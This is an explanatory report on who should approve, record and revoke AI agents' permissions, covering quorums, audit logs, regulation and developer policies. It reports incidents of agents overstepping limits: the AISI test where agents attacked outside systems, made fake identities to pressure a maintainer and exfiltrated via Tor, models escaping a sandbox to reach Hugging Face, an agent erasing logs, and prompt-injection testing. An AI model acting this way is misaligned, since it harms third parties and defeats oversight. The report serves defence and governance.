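The company gathers the evidence, but the California DMV decides and may consult outside experts. Under the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the department also can't approve a driverless deployment until 30 days after it gives public notice. The California Public Utilities Commission issues separate pilot and deployment permits, which are listed in its *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*.

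To add a new type of road, a new area or different hours to its deployment permit, a self-driving car company must submit an updated safety case and at least 25,000 test miles, then wait for approval. The test miles must cover the conditions in which the company wants the car to operate. To use freeways, for example, it has to test on freeways, first with a driver who can take over. A company could likewise let an AI agent use new access under close supervision before deciding whether to grant it permanently.

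Mileage alone proves little about rare accidents. By the rule of three, a fleet that has driven 50,000 miles without a collision could still have an underlying rate of about one every 17,000 miles. The rules don't require those miles to be collision-free, so the decision depends heavily on the safety case and the DMV's judgment.

Problems can also appear after a company has passed every stage. In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's cars from state freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* linked the decision to cars driving through construction zones, the kind of unusual case a long record can miss.

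### When the supplier replaces the model

The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to tell the DMV which software version its test vehicles use. But software updates aren't on the lists of changes that require a new application for driverless testing or deployment, so a car may keep its permit after an update that changes how it drives.

The proposals for AI agents are stricter. Under *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a change of model, tools or environment can invalidate a certificate. The developer would then have to apply again, although a minor update could get a faster review. According to Agentic Trust, a website that describes the alliance's framework, a new underlying model resets an agent's evaluation entirely.

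A full reset fits the evidence, but it could make promotion impossible. The framework's minimum periods add up to 14 weeks, so an agent whose supplier replaced the model every three months would never become a Principal. Companies would have a strong incentive to call every update minor to avoid the reset.

Keeping the whole record would be worse, because a model that is better on average can still fail where its predecessor succeeded. For example, Anthropic's improved classifier missed a few of the attacks the old one caught.

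Part of an agent's record can reasonably carry over when its model is replaced. Evidence that the sandbox blocks unauthorized network traffic is still useful because the sandbox's rules haven't changed, although a more capable model may find new ways around them. Evidence that the old model ignored planted instructions doesn't carry over. If the supplier allows it, the team could keep using the old version while the new one repeats the hardest tests and does some supervised work. If the supplier switches models without warning, the agent should return to narrower access until the new model has done both.

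### Evidence for internet access

The software team wants its coding agent, which by now can write to the repository, to have open internet access so that it can read documentation and download packages. A count of successful code changes wouldn't tell the approver much about this request. The approver should see:

- **The need.** A log of the sites the agent tried to reach over several weeks, with the tasks that failed because it couldn't. If nearly all the attempts were to six documentation sites and one package registry, the team doesn't need the whole internet.
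- **What could leak or change.** A list of the private code, passwords and customer data the agent can read, and a plain statement of what it could do by combining internet access with its permission to write code.
- **A supervised trial.** Results from the agent using the internet on a copy of the repository with the secrets removed, while a person approves each new site. The report should give the number of tasks, every failure, and who checked the work.
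- **Hostile tests.** Results from pages with planted instructions, misleading packages and attempts to make the agent send out fake passwords. The approver needs the number of attempts as well as the number that succeeded.
- **Limits outside the model.** Proof that the network rules block unapproved destinations even when the agent tries to reach them, and that someone can cut the connection quickly.
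- **The exact system tested.** The model version, instructions and tools, so that everyone knows which changes require new tests.

*Agent Blueprint Promotion Gates*, a January 2026 set of checks for agents in financial services, requires some of the same evidence. For its higher-risk agents, an automated scan must find no exposed credentials or known prompt injection vulnerabilities and confirm that every route for sending data out is blocked. The team must also test a way to restore the previous version before release. The named approvers at that stage include the business owner, a change board and compliance staff.

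But the checks also allow conditional approval, for example with bias testing due within seven days. The software team shouldn't accept a similar promise to run hostile tests later, because the agent could send code to a stranger before anyone ran them.

Suppose the team tries 300 pages with planted instructions and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, an attacker who got the agent to read 100 such pages would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Even after 3,000 failed attempts, that chance could still be nearly 10%. The approver therefore has good reason to refuse open access and instead allow only the six documentation sites and the registry, after the passwords have been moved out of the repository. Even an approved registry can carry a malicious package, so the agent should install new packages only in the sandbox until somebody has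 checked them.

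## What should be recorded, reviewed and withdrawn after a grant?

Suppose the approvers give the software team's coding agent the narrower internet access, to six documentation sites and one package registry. A year later, an auditor may want to know why the agent has this access. Some of the approvers may have left by then, so the reasons have to be clear from the record alone.

### What the record should contain

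A record of this grant could look like the one below, which uses invented names and figures:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requester | Dana, owner of the repository |
| Approvers | Priya (security) and Tom (live service) agreed. Lena (build systems) didn't vote. Rule: 2-of-3, any rejection blocks |
| Agent | Account `code-agent-1`, with its model version, instructions and tool list |
| Access before | Read and write in one repository, no internet |
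| New access | Read six named documentation sites, download from one named registry into the sandbox |
| Refused | Open internet access |
| Evidence seen | Log of blocked requests, report on the supervised trial, results from 300 pages with planted instructions, test of the network rules |
| Reasons | Missing packages stopped 41 tasks in September. Open access refused because 300 clean tests can't rule out a 1% success rate for attackers |
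| Approved | October 5, 2026, 10:00 |
| Starts | October 6, 2026, 10:00 |
| Ends | January 4, 2027, unless renewed |
| Delegation | Developer → `code-agent-1` → sub-agents, which may read the documentation sites for one task and can't pass the access on |

The record should include copies of the evidence, because a link may lead to a later version that the approvers never saw. It should also include the refusal of open access, so that if somebody asks for it again in November, a new approver can see that colleagues already turned it down.

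If a sub-agent leaks code, for example, the delegation row helps an investigator trace the leak back to the coding agent, the developer who started the task and the people who approved the access. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes adding a signed receipt at each step of a delegation chain to show which system added each participant.

### Keeping the log out of reach

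An agent with access to its own log can erase it, as the patching agent did with the firewall logs in the earlier scenario. An approver who let a bad request through may also want to change the log, for example by adding a test result that nobody had at the time. The log should therefore be kept in an account that neither the agent nor the approvers control. It should also be *append-only*, meaning that their software can add entries but not change or delete them.

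The log's own administrator could still alter it. To make that visible, the log can link its entries with *hashes*, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data behind them. Each hash covers one record and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

where rᵢ is record number i and H is the hash function. If somebody changes the end date in record 40, h₄₀ changes, and so does every hash after it. An administrator could recalculate them all, so somebody independent, such as the auditor, should receive the latest hash every day. A rewritten log won't match the auditor's copy.

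Large logs often use a *Merkle tree*, which pairs up the records' hashes, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. Anyone who has that final hash can confirm that a record belongs to the log without downloading the rest. In a log of 90,000 records, the check needs at most 17 other hashes. If the administrator shows different versions of the log to the auditor and the security team, the auditor and the team can find out by comparing their final hashes.

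Hashes can't reveal a change that nobody recorded. If an administrator gives the agent network access directly and doesn't log it, the log will still look consistent. The company could set the network system to reject any change that has no record. It could also compare the agent's actual permissions with the log every night.

### Authorization receipts

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a format for approval records that outsiders can check. Like Schrock's quorum proposal, it is an Internet-Draft from EMILIA Protocol with no standards status. Its August 2026 revision expires on February 17, 2027. As in the quorum proposal, each approver's device signs a hash of the exact action. The signature also covers the policy version, the requester's identity and a deadline. The system that carries out the action rejects any approval that has already been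 used. Software then combines the action, the signatures and a Merkle proof into a receipt.

The agent can give a reason of up to 280 characters for asking a person. Schrock treats the reason only as a claim, because a planted instruction could have led the agent to write it.

The format covers single actions, and changing a permission is an action. The team could get a receipt for adding seven addresses to the agent's allowed list, and the auditor could check it later without access to the company's systems. The receipt wouldn't show whether the agent still has the permission. In Schrock's words, "a receipt is evidence, not authorization." The receipt would still pass the offline check if somebody revoked the approver's key an hour after the approval, so the company also needs a current list of its grants.

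A valid signature also proves little if the wrong party controls the list of approvers. A company running the receipt service could enroll its own key under Priya's name. Schrock wants the organization that relies on the approvals to control the list, or at least to countersign each new entry.

The protection a receipt gives depends on where the approval is checked. In the strongest arrangement, the system that changes the permission verifies the approval first. A separate program between the agent and that system is weaker, because someone who controls the program's code can bypass it. In the weakest arrangement, the change happens regardless and the receipt only documents it. The draft requires each receipt to state which arrangement produced it, but EMILIA's own software doesn't do this yet.

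Some companies must keep approval records for years. Schrock (2026), in *Long-Term, Crypto-Agile Preservation of Authorization Evidence (EP-EVIDENCE-RECORD)*, cites five years under DORA, the European Union's rules on digital resilience in finance, and six under HIPAA. The methods that protect a signature can weaken in that time, so a company may need to renew the protection before they fail.

### Two kinds of log

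An action log records what the agent did, such as downloading a package at 2:03 p.m. A permission log records changes to what the agent may do and who made them. Suppose an administrator gives the agent access to the whole internet for 20 minutes and then restores the old list of allowed addresses. Afterward, the settings look correct, and the action log shows only a few unfamiliar addresses. An investigator needs the permission log to find out who opened the network and whether anyone had approved it.

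If the coding agent works under Dana's account, both logs record its actions as Dana's. After a change to the network rules, nobody can tell from the logs whether Dana or the agent widened the agent's access.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) describes a survey in which 68% of organizations couldn't clearly tell AI agent activity from human activity.

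### How many companies can audit their agents?

On October 22, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. The survey found that 70% of organizations let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) attributes the research to Illumio, which sells software for limiting what computers on a network can reach.

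The article's one-line summary shortens the first finding to "70% of organizations let agents act without human sign-off." The longer wording is a narrower claim, because a company that lets an agent sort support tickets alone but requires approval for everything else could still count toward the 70%.

The two percentages also come from separate questions. If both cover all 1,100 respondents, 51% can't audit every action, so between 21% and 51% of organizations have handed over decisions and can't fully audit the results. These figures are respondents' own assessments, which can be generous. In response to a more general question in the survey, 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data.

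Lagonsin also reports that 26% were comfortable with AI granting or revoking access without supervision. That figure combines two very different powers. A company can usually restore access that an AI system wrongly removed, but it can't undo everything an agent did with access it shouldn't have had.

Other surveys, also paid for by security companies, had broadly similar results. Pogorelec's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) covers a Palo Alto Networks report. According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, 94% of enterprises trust that their agents don't have too much access, but only 33% enforce it.

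### Do access reviews remove access?

In a periodic *access review*, a manager or system owner goes through a list of permissions and decides which to keep. In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues observe that organizations tend to give their members too much access, which is why regulators require regular checks. Yet reviewers revoke very little, which Baumer and colleagues attribute to the reviews' poor usability.

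Reviewing access is also hard. The interviews in *To authorize or not authorize* (2014) identified difficulties including the number of permissions, their technical complexity, the frequency of reviews, human error and exceptional cases. A reviewer has to know a person's job, what access they have and how they got it. Both studies concern people's access. Reviewing an agent's access may be easier in one respect, because a good action log shows which permissions it has used.

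The alternative is a grant that lapses unless somebody renews it. The difference between the two lies in what happens when nobody answers. Suppose a check takes place every 90 days, a share s of checks get no answer, and reviewers who do answer keep an unneeded permission with probability a. At each check, the chance that an unneeded permission ends is

- (1 − s)(1 − a) under a review, because silence keeps it;
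- s + (1 − s)(1 − a) under a lapsing grant, because silence ends it.

If that chance is p and the need can end at any point between checks, the permission survives for an average of 90/p − 45 days after anyone last needed it. With a = 0.9, this gives:

| | Review | Lapsing grant |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers | 2.3 years | 2.3 years |
| Half of the checks get no answer | 4.8 years | 4 months |

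These inputs are only illustrations, but the first row shows that an end date doesn't help if people renew everything. The renewal form for the coding agent could list how often it used each site and drop the unused ones unless Dana explains why they should stay. Someone should also review the approvers. Schrock suggests tracking how often they refuse requests, because approvers who never do may be treating approval as a formality.

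An end date also limits how long companies can put off restricting an agent, because the permission lapses on a date set in advance. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio executive, told Zorz that companies delay restricting a new agent until they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes."

Grants that lapse unless someone renews them can cut off access that somebody still needs. *d-MABE* (2019), a design for hospital records, blocks staff from patient records if they don't periodically renew their registration. A doctor who forgot could lose access in the middle of a shift. Much less harm is done when a coding agent loses access to a documentation site, so lapsing grants suit most agent permissions, with a reminder a week or two before they expire.

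### When to withdraw access, and who may do it

Some events shouldn't wait for the next renewal:

| What happened | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent exceeded its grant or tried to | Suspend the access and investigate |
| The supplier changed the model or a tool | Return to narrower access until new tests are complete |
| Evidence for the grant was false, or someone took over an approver's account | Suspend the access and hold a new vote |
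| The log has an unexplained gap | Suspend the access until someone explains it |
| The task ended, or the agent's owner left | End the grant unless a new owner requests it |

In a survey by the research firm EMA, 65% of enterprises said they had seen AI agents act out of scope (Mascellino, 2026).

Each agent needs a named owner who watches for these events. Nandakumara would make the business leader who approved the agent's use responsible for the outcome, and the head of security responsible for how quickly someone can stop the agent. Many agents have no clear owner. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 15% of organizations said that more than three-quarters of their agents had one.

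Several people should have to agree before an agent gets wider access, but any one of them should be able to narrow it. Suppose three people watch the coding agent and each has a 50% chance of recognizing a problem, independently of the others. If any one of them can cut off access, there is an 87.5% chance that somebody will. If two have to agree, the chance falls to 50%. A mistaken suspension usually loses a few hours of the agent's work, and the team can reverse it.

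That reasoning fails where losing access is dangerous. AWS requires a vote before anyone can disconnect a recovery account from a company's backups, presumably because an attacker would want to disconnect it. Cutting off an agent halfway through a release could also break the live service, so the team should decide in advance how to stop the agent's work safely.

Removing a setting can also widen the agent's access. For example, deleting a deny rule or a required approver lets the agent do more, so one person shouldn't be able to do it alone.

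Restoring an agent's access also expands its permissions, so it should need the usual approvals, along with evidence that somebody has fixed the problem that led to the withdrawal. *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026) describes a similar rule in a monitoring system for web applications. When a user regains access, the system doesn't restore their earlier "confirmed" status until it has new evidence.

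### Making a withdrawal take effect

Deleting a permission from a list may not stop the agent immediately, because the agent may still have a token that services accept until it expires. If the token has an hour left and the agent takes two actions a second, it could take 7,200 more actions.

Shorter-lived tokens reduce the number of unauthorized actions an agent can take after a withdrawal, but a faster agent can still take more of them. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes a proposal by Parakhin that limits permissions by number of actions instead of time. If the agent has to check its permission again after every 50 actions, it can take at most 50 after a withdrawal, however fast it works. Tallam also describes a protocol that sends out the revocation directly and takes effect within a second.

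Speed also depends on noticing the problem. Pogorelec (2026), in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, covers a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix, in which detection and response took an average of 15 hours. An agent handling 1,000 tasks a day would complete about 625 in that time, so a one-second cutoff helps little unless a person or an automatic monitor triggers it promptly.

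Sub-agents may have their own tokens. These keep working after the team cancels the coding agent's token, unless each one refers back to the original grant and services check the whole chain. Internet access is simpler to withdraw if all the agents' traffic passes through one gateway, because the team can block the addresses there for every agent, whatever tokens they have.

An agent may also remember a permission after losing it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents whose stored memory still contained revoked text. In a scenario about approval to deploy, the agents acted on the revoked text in 140 of 180 runs. In another set of scenarios, they took the unsafe action in 116 of 900 runs even though their instructions included a rule against it. A filter that kept revoked text from being retrieved reduced both counts to zero. A gateway or permission check can block an action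 the agent wrongly believes it may take, but only if somebody has removed the access there too.

Even a complete withdrawal affects only what the agent does next. If the coding agent has downloaded a malicious package, the package stays in the sandbox, and perhaps in the repository, after the registry is blocked. The team has to use the action log to find what the agent brought in and replace any passwords it could have read. Then it has to try to reach a blocked site from the agent's account to confirm that the connection is closed.

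## What do governments and AI developers require?

Governments have mostly given advice about AI agents' permissions, and that advice lets each organization choose who approves additional permissions. A few binding rules require several people to agree, but they cover biometric identification and weapons. AI developers' own sign-off rules mainly concern the release of models.

### Guidance from five countries

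The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. This non-binding guidance recommends practices for the companies that build, sell and run agents.

The agencies recommend prohibiting agents from modifying their own privileges and from "initiating unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". Read literally, the delegation rule might let an agent delegate without approval as long as the delegation has an end date and a record. Under the ban on self-modification, two agents could still widen each other's access. The agencies presumably don't intend that, since elsewhere they list an agent escalating another agent's privileges as a danger. A company that adopts the ban should also prohibit agents from modifying other agents' privileges.

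The agencies also want system designers or operators, rather than the AI system, to decide when an action needs human approval. A fixed list of actions that always go to a person clearly meets this recommendation. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review are harder to classify, because in both a second model decides whether many actions can go ahead without the user. That model is separate from the working agent but arguably part of the same system. A company could remove the doubt by listing the actions that always need a person's approval and letting the second model review the rest.

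The agencies suggest that multiple agents approve moderate-stakes actions. High-stakes actions also need a person's approval. Organizations are supposed to sort actions by their likely impact and whether anyone could reverse them. The agencies don't say how many agents must agree or whether those agents should use different models. If the approvers are copies of one model, their agreement may add little assurance.

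The agencies recommend widening access and autonomy in phases and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce an agent's scope. They don't set a minimum record an agent needs to move to the next phase. After an incident at OpenAI, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated in July that autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance mature. The guidance recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, but contains no recommendation to widen them automatically when it behaves well.

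One of the agencies' scenarios shows why approval at launch isn't enough. A company uses an agent to sort customer support requests and connects it to another firm's scheduling tool, which the company gives broad access at startup without a careful review. An attacker takes over the tool, and the agent keeps relying on stored authorization decisions that nobody has rechecked. The attacker can then reach customers' accounts and, through neighboring agents, billing and refunds. To prevent this, the agencies want a central system to check authorization at every request.

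They also recommend logging every change to an agent's identity or privileges and auditing the log regularly. A company should keep a registry of approved agents, compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any unlisted ones. If an agent asks to delete logs, the request should wait until a person has reviewed it.

The guidance tells organizations to define who owns the risk, but it doesn't specify which job titles should approve permission grants, and it sets no quorum or waiting period for them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ISM March 2026 changes* (2026) had already added a principle to Australia's security manual that makes the board or executive committee accountable for keeping AI secure, controllable and human-supervised. However, a board can be accountable for an agent without being told about individual grants.

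The agencies' broadest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That advice probably rules out letting the software team's coding agent deploy to a live service, however many people approve.

### Older controls and newer frameworks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more specific about the number of approvers in SP 800-53, its catalog of security controls. Federal agencies must draw on the catalog, and many companies use it voluntarily. Its dual authorization control, which G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* reproduces, requires two authorized individuals to approve certain commands before they run. The organization chooses the commands, so the software team could include any change to an agent's permissions. Two agents wouldn't meet the requirement, because NIST's wording specifies individuals.

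NIST also suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder, and warns organizations to consider the risk of dual authorization when public safety requires an immediate response. This fits the earlier point that cutting off an agent's access often can't wait, though widening it usually can.

Under the separation-of-duties control in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, security staff who administer access shouldn't also administer audits. For example, the person who changes the network rules for the software team's coding agent shouldn't run the permission log. The catalog also has a control requiring two people to approve moving or deleting audit records. Tenable's *Dual Authorization* gives that control's wording from an older revision.

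NIST recommends baseline sets of controls for systems of different sensitivity. The moderate and high baselines include separation of duties but neither of the two dual authorization controls. An organization can therefore meet the high baseline while letting one administrator widen an agent's access without a second person's approval.

NIST's newer work on agents is at an early stage. In February 2026, it released a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In the draft, NIST asks industry and government how organizations should identify and control agents that act with limited supervision, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. NIST also proposes a project to adapt existing identity and access management systems. *Advancing Standards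 for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo's (2026) summary of a conference session on NIST's next steps, reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has no rule yet on who approves an agent's access, so companies have to adapt the older controls.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organizations to limit an agent's tools, data and autonomy before deployment, and to choose checkpoints where a person must approve, particularly for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also divides responsibility among senior decision-makers, product teams, security staff and users. Like the five-country guidance, it lets each organization decide how many approvers to require. It asks organizations to check that human oversight keeps working, because people can come to trust a system that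 has been reliable so far.

### Laws that require more than one person

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as identifying people by comparing faces on a street camera with a database. An organization may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

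This rule applies to single decisions, so it is closer to an action approval than a permission grant. It doesn't cover who may connect the system to a larger database or more cameras, although either change could affect far more people than one match.

The word "separately" matters because second checks often aren't independent, as with the nurses' double checks. But the Act's introductory text allows the person operating the system to be one of the two checkers, and suggests that automatic logs of the separate checks may be enough. GitHub's rule for Copilot is stricter because it doesn't count the approval of the developer who asked for the change.

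The two-person rule also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the most likely uses of the technology. The rule doesn't apply to these uses if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. It was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment to the Act postponed it to December 2, 2027.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires agreement at a much higher level. It covers autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. In its January 2023 version, most such systems need two senior reviews:

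| Stage | Officials who must approve |
|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Before use in the field | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |

Each stage requires approval from all three officials, a 3-of-3 quorum, so any one of them can block the system. The officials have different responsibilities, so they are less likely to all overlook the same problem. The second review comes after testing, when they can ask whether the weapon worked as its designers promised.

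The directive also requires new reviews for a variant of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment differ substantially from those the officials considered. A company could apply the same rule to its agents.

Some defensive systems under human supervision don't need senior review, including those that protect bases and ships from sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews, but not the legal review, for urgent military need. The process is far too slow for most software permissions. Its most useful feature for a company is that it names each approver by office, so everyone knows in advance whose agreement is needed.

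### Who signs off at AI developers?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. The frameworks name some of the people who make the final decisions.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or a delegate, decides whether to deploy a model and accepts any remaining risk. The advisory group can object but can't block the decision. The board can reverse it, and a board committee oversees the process.

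The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. If they approved a deployment, they had to share their reasons with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. Employees could report violations of the policy anonymously. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and built it around published risk reports.

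Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 assigned approval to corporate bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council. It didn't specify how many members had to agree or whether a single member could block a decision.

These frameworks mainly cover whether a company may deploy a model and what safeguards the model needs. They don't specify who approves a particular agent's access to the company's code, computing clusters or network. An employee who wants to connect an agent to an internal database presumably goes through the company's ordinary access process, which outsiders can't see. One exception is access to model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it required two-party authorization for this access, which is much closer to a quorum for granting permissions than anything in the frameworks' deployment rules.

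*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given researchers from METR, an independent evaluation group, employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews. Reviewers with that access may be able to find out how the company decides whether to give an agent more permissions, but reviewing a decision doesn't give them a vote on it.

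Even a careful approval process covers only the access that somebody asks for. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate described an OpenAI test of hacking ability in which GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype gained access that nobody had granted them. The models got out of their intended test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted. They reached the internet and then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, while looking for the test's solution.

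OpenAI has since introduced a stricter general rule, announcing in October that it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). A ban is easier to check than a series of individual approvals because any connection is a violation. Whoever can make exceptions to the ban has the authority to grant access.

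### Internet access at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test that went wrong after AISI deliberately gave agents broad network access.

The agents had to break into simulated company networks and find a protected piece of data. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools and work under conditions like a human attacker's. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full ability.

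In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or systems outside the test, or otherwise beyond its scope. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

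The activity began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. By then the agents had been active for about three days, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

#### Who approved the setup?

AISI's report doesn't name anyone who approved the internet access. It describes open access as standard in the institute's cyber testing. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Mythos 5 therefore got open internet access under a decision AISI had made about weaker models.

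This is a more serious version of the overnight model change problem. If the permission had expired whenever AISI tested a new model, someone would have had to decide again whether to grant it.

The setup also switched off the model's cyber classifiers and gave it internet access, a combination riskier than either change alone. A model without the classifiers can do only limited damage in a closed network, and one with internet access may still refuse to attack a real person. An approver would have needed to consider the two changes together. The developers had some involvement too, since AISI can switch off the classifiers only because it is a trusted testing partner. In a statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it would review how it assesses requests to enable internet access or lower safeguards. Neither OpenAI's statement nor AISI's report names the people who agreed to the July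 setup.

#### Would clearer instructions have helped?

The instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. But according to OpenAI, they didn't specify how the agents could use the internet. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI's technical report lists this omission as one of five possible contributing factors. In some runs, an error in the task also led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope.

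Better instructions might have prevented some of the actions, but not reliably. AISI found that agents misbehaved in some runs even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. The programmer Willison (2026) thought the result "entirely unsurprising" given that AISI had combined open internet access with disabled classifiers. AISI says it didn't anticipate behavior this severe. Both accounts suggest putting a firmer limit at the network level.

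The agents needed the internet mainly to get tools, so AISI could have allowed downloads from a short list of sites. That alone might not have been enough, because GitHub is a common source of tools and also where the agent posted its malicious code. The network controls would have had to let agents download from GitHub but stop them from creating accounts or posting.

A short trial might also have missed the problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). If each run had independently carried that risk, ten trial runs would have had a 10% chance of showing no such actions. The actual runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

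#### What changed afterward?

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. In August, it said it would add finer network controls to its cyber tests, as it already had in all its other evaluations. It also promised monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. Internet access would now need active justification.

On October 1, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluation work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had helped, and AISI had also worked on how it makes decisions about risk. Later that month, Anthropic noted that internet access was no longer standard in AISI's cyber testing.

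Requiring a justification means that someone has to ask for access, so the institute can refuse or narrow it.

A different kind of failure, which a permission process wouldn't have prevented, came to light the same week. OpenAI reported that Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The fictional target in one test happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models also reached real systems because of an error in an outside company's test environment.

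Together with OpenAI's own test, these cases show three ways for an agent to reach the internet:

| Test | How the agents got access | What might have stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber test | AISI switched it on | A fresh decision for each new model, with a narrower grant |
| Irregular's test | A configuration error | Trying to reach an outside site before the test started |
| OpenAI's internal test | The models exploited an unknown flaw | Additional barriers and live monitoring |

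In November, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* advised organizations that test AI agents to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, to use credentials that they can revoke quickly, and to practice an emergency shutdown. It also warned against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The guidance is mainly for the senior leaders who authorize the tests, including chief information security officers.

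## Who should approve which change?

At least five people or groups could reasonably claim the right to widen an agent's access, and each has a weakness that another could cover:

| Who decides | Strongest case | Conflict of interest | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Knows what the task is for | Wants the task finished | Other people's data and systems |
| Team that runs the agent | Has watched the agent work and can read its logs | Benefits from a faster agent | Harm that falls outside the team |
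| Owner of the data or system | Answers for it and knows what access to it allows | Bears the risk without sharing the benefit, so may refuse too much | What the agent can do elsewhere |
| Security function | Sees access across the company and knows how attackers work | Gets blamed for breaches, but rarely for delays | Whether the work needs the access |
| Central committee | Can weigh business value against risk for the whole company | May include the people who want the project | Technical detail |

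Users have a natural claim to approve changes when the agent uses their access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the user as the source of the agent's legitimate authority, although the organization running the agent can still refuse the user's requests. But users may be poor at setting limits in advance. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies users wrote beforehand blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. People explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that highly capable systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more permissions.

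The evidence for letting system owners decide comes from Microsoft's cloud network, where each team writes the access policies for the tools it owns. Malik and colleagues report that after Microsoft moved these decisions from a central group to the owners, the median time to change a policy fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between policies fell from 8.2 a month to 1.4. This was a before-and-after comparison over eight months, so growing experience may explain part of the improvement. The figures also don't measure whether the owners made the right decisions. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement assumes owners know enough about security, and Microsoft keeps some central limits that owners can't override.

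The *Agent Promotion Checklist*, written for financial firms, gives a committee the final decision on agents that deal with customers. It requires approval from the AI governance lead, the compliance officer, the head of security, the business owner and, for customer-facing agents, the general counsel. The business owner also prepares the request, so one of the five approvers already supports it before the review begins.

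### Do committees make changes safer?

The best evidence on committees comes from ordinary software releases. At many companies, significant changes need approval from a change advisory board, a group outside the development team. DORA, a Google research program unrelated to the EU law with the same abbreviation, has studied how well this works.

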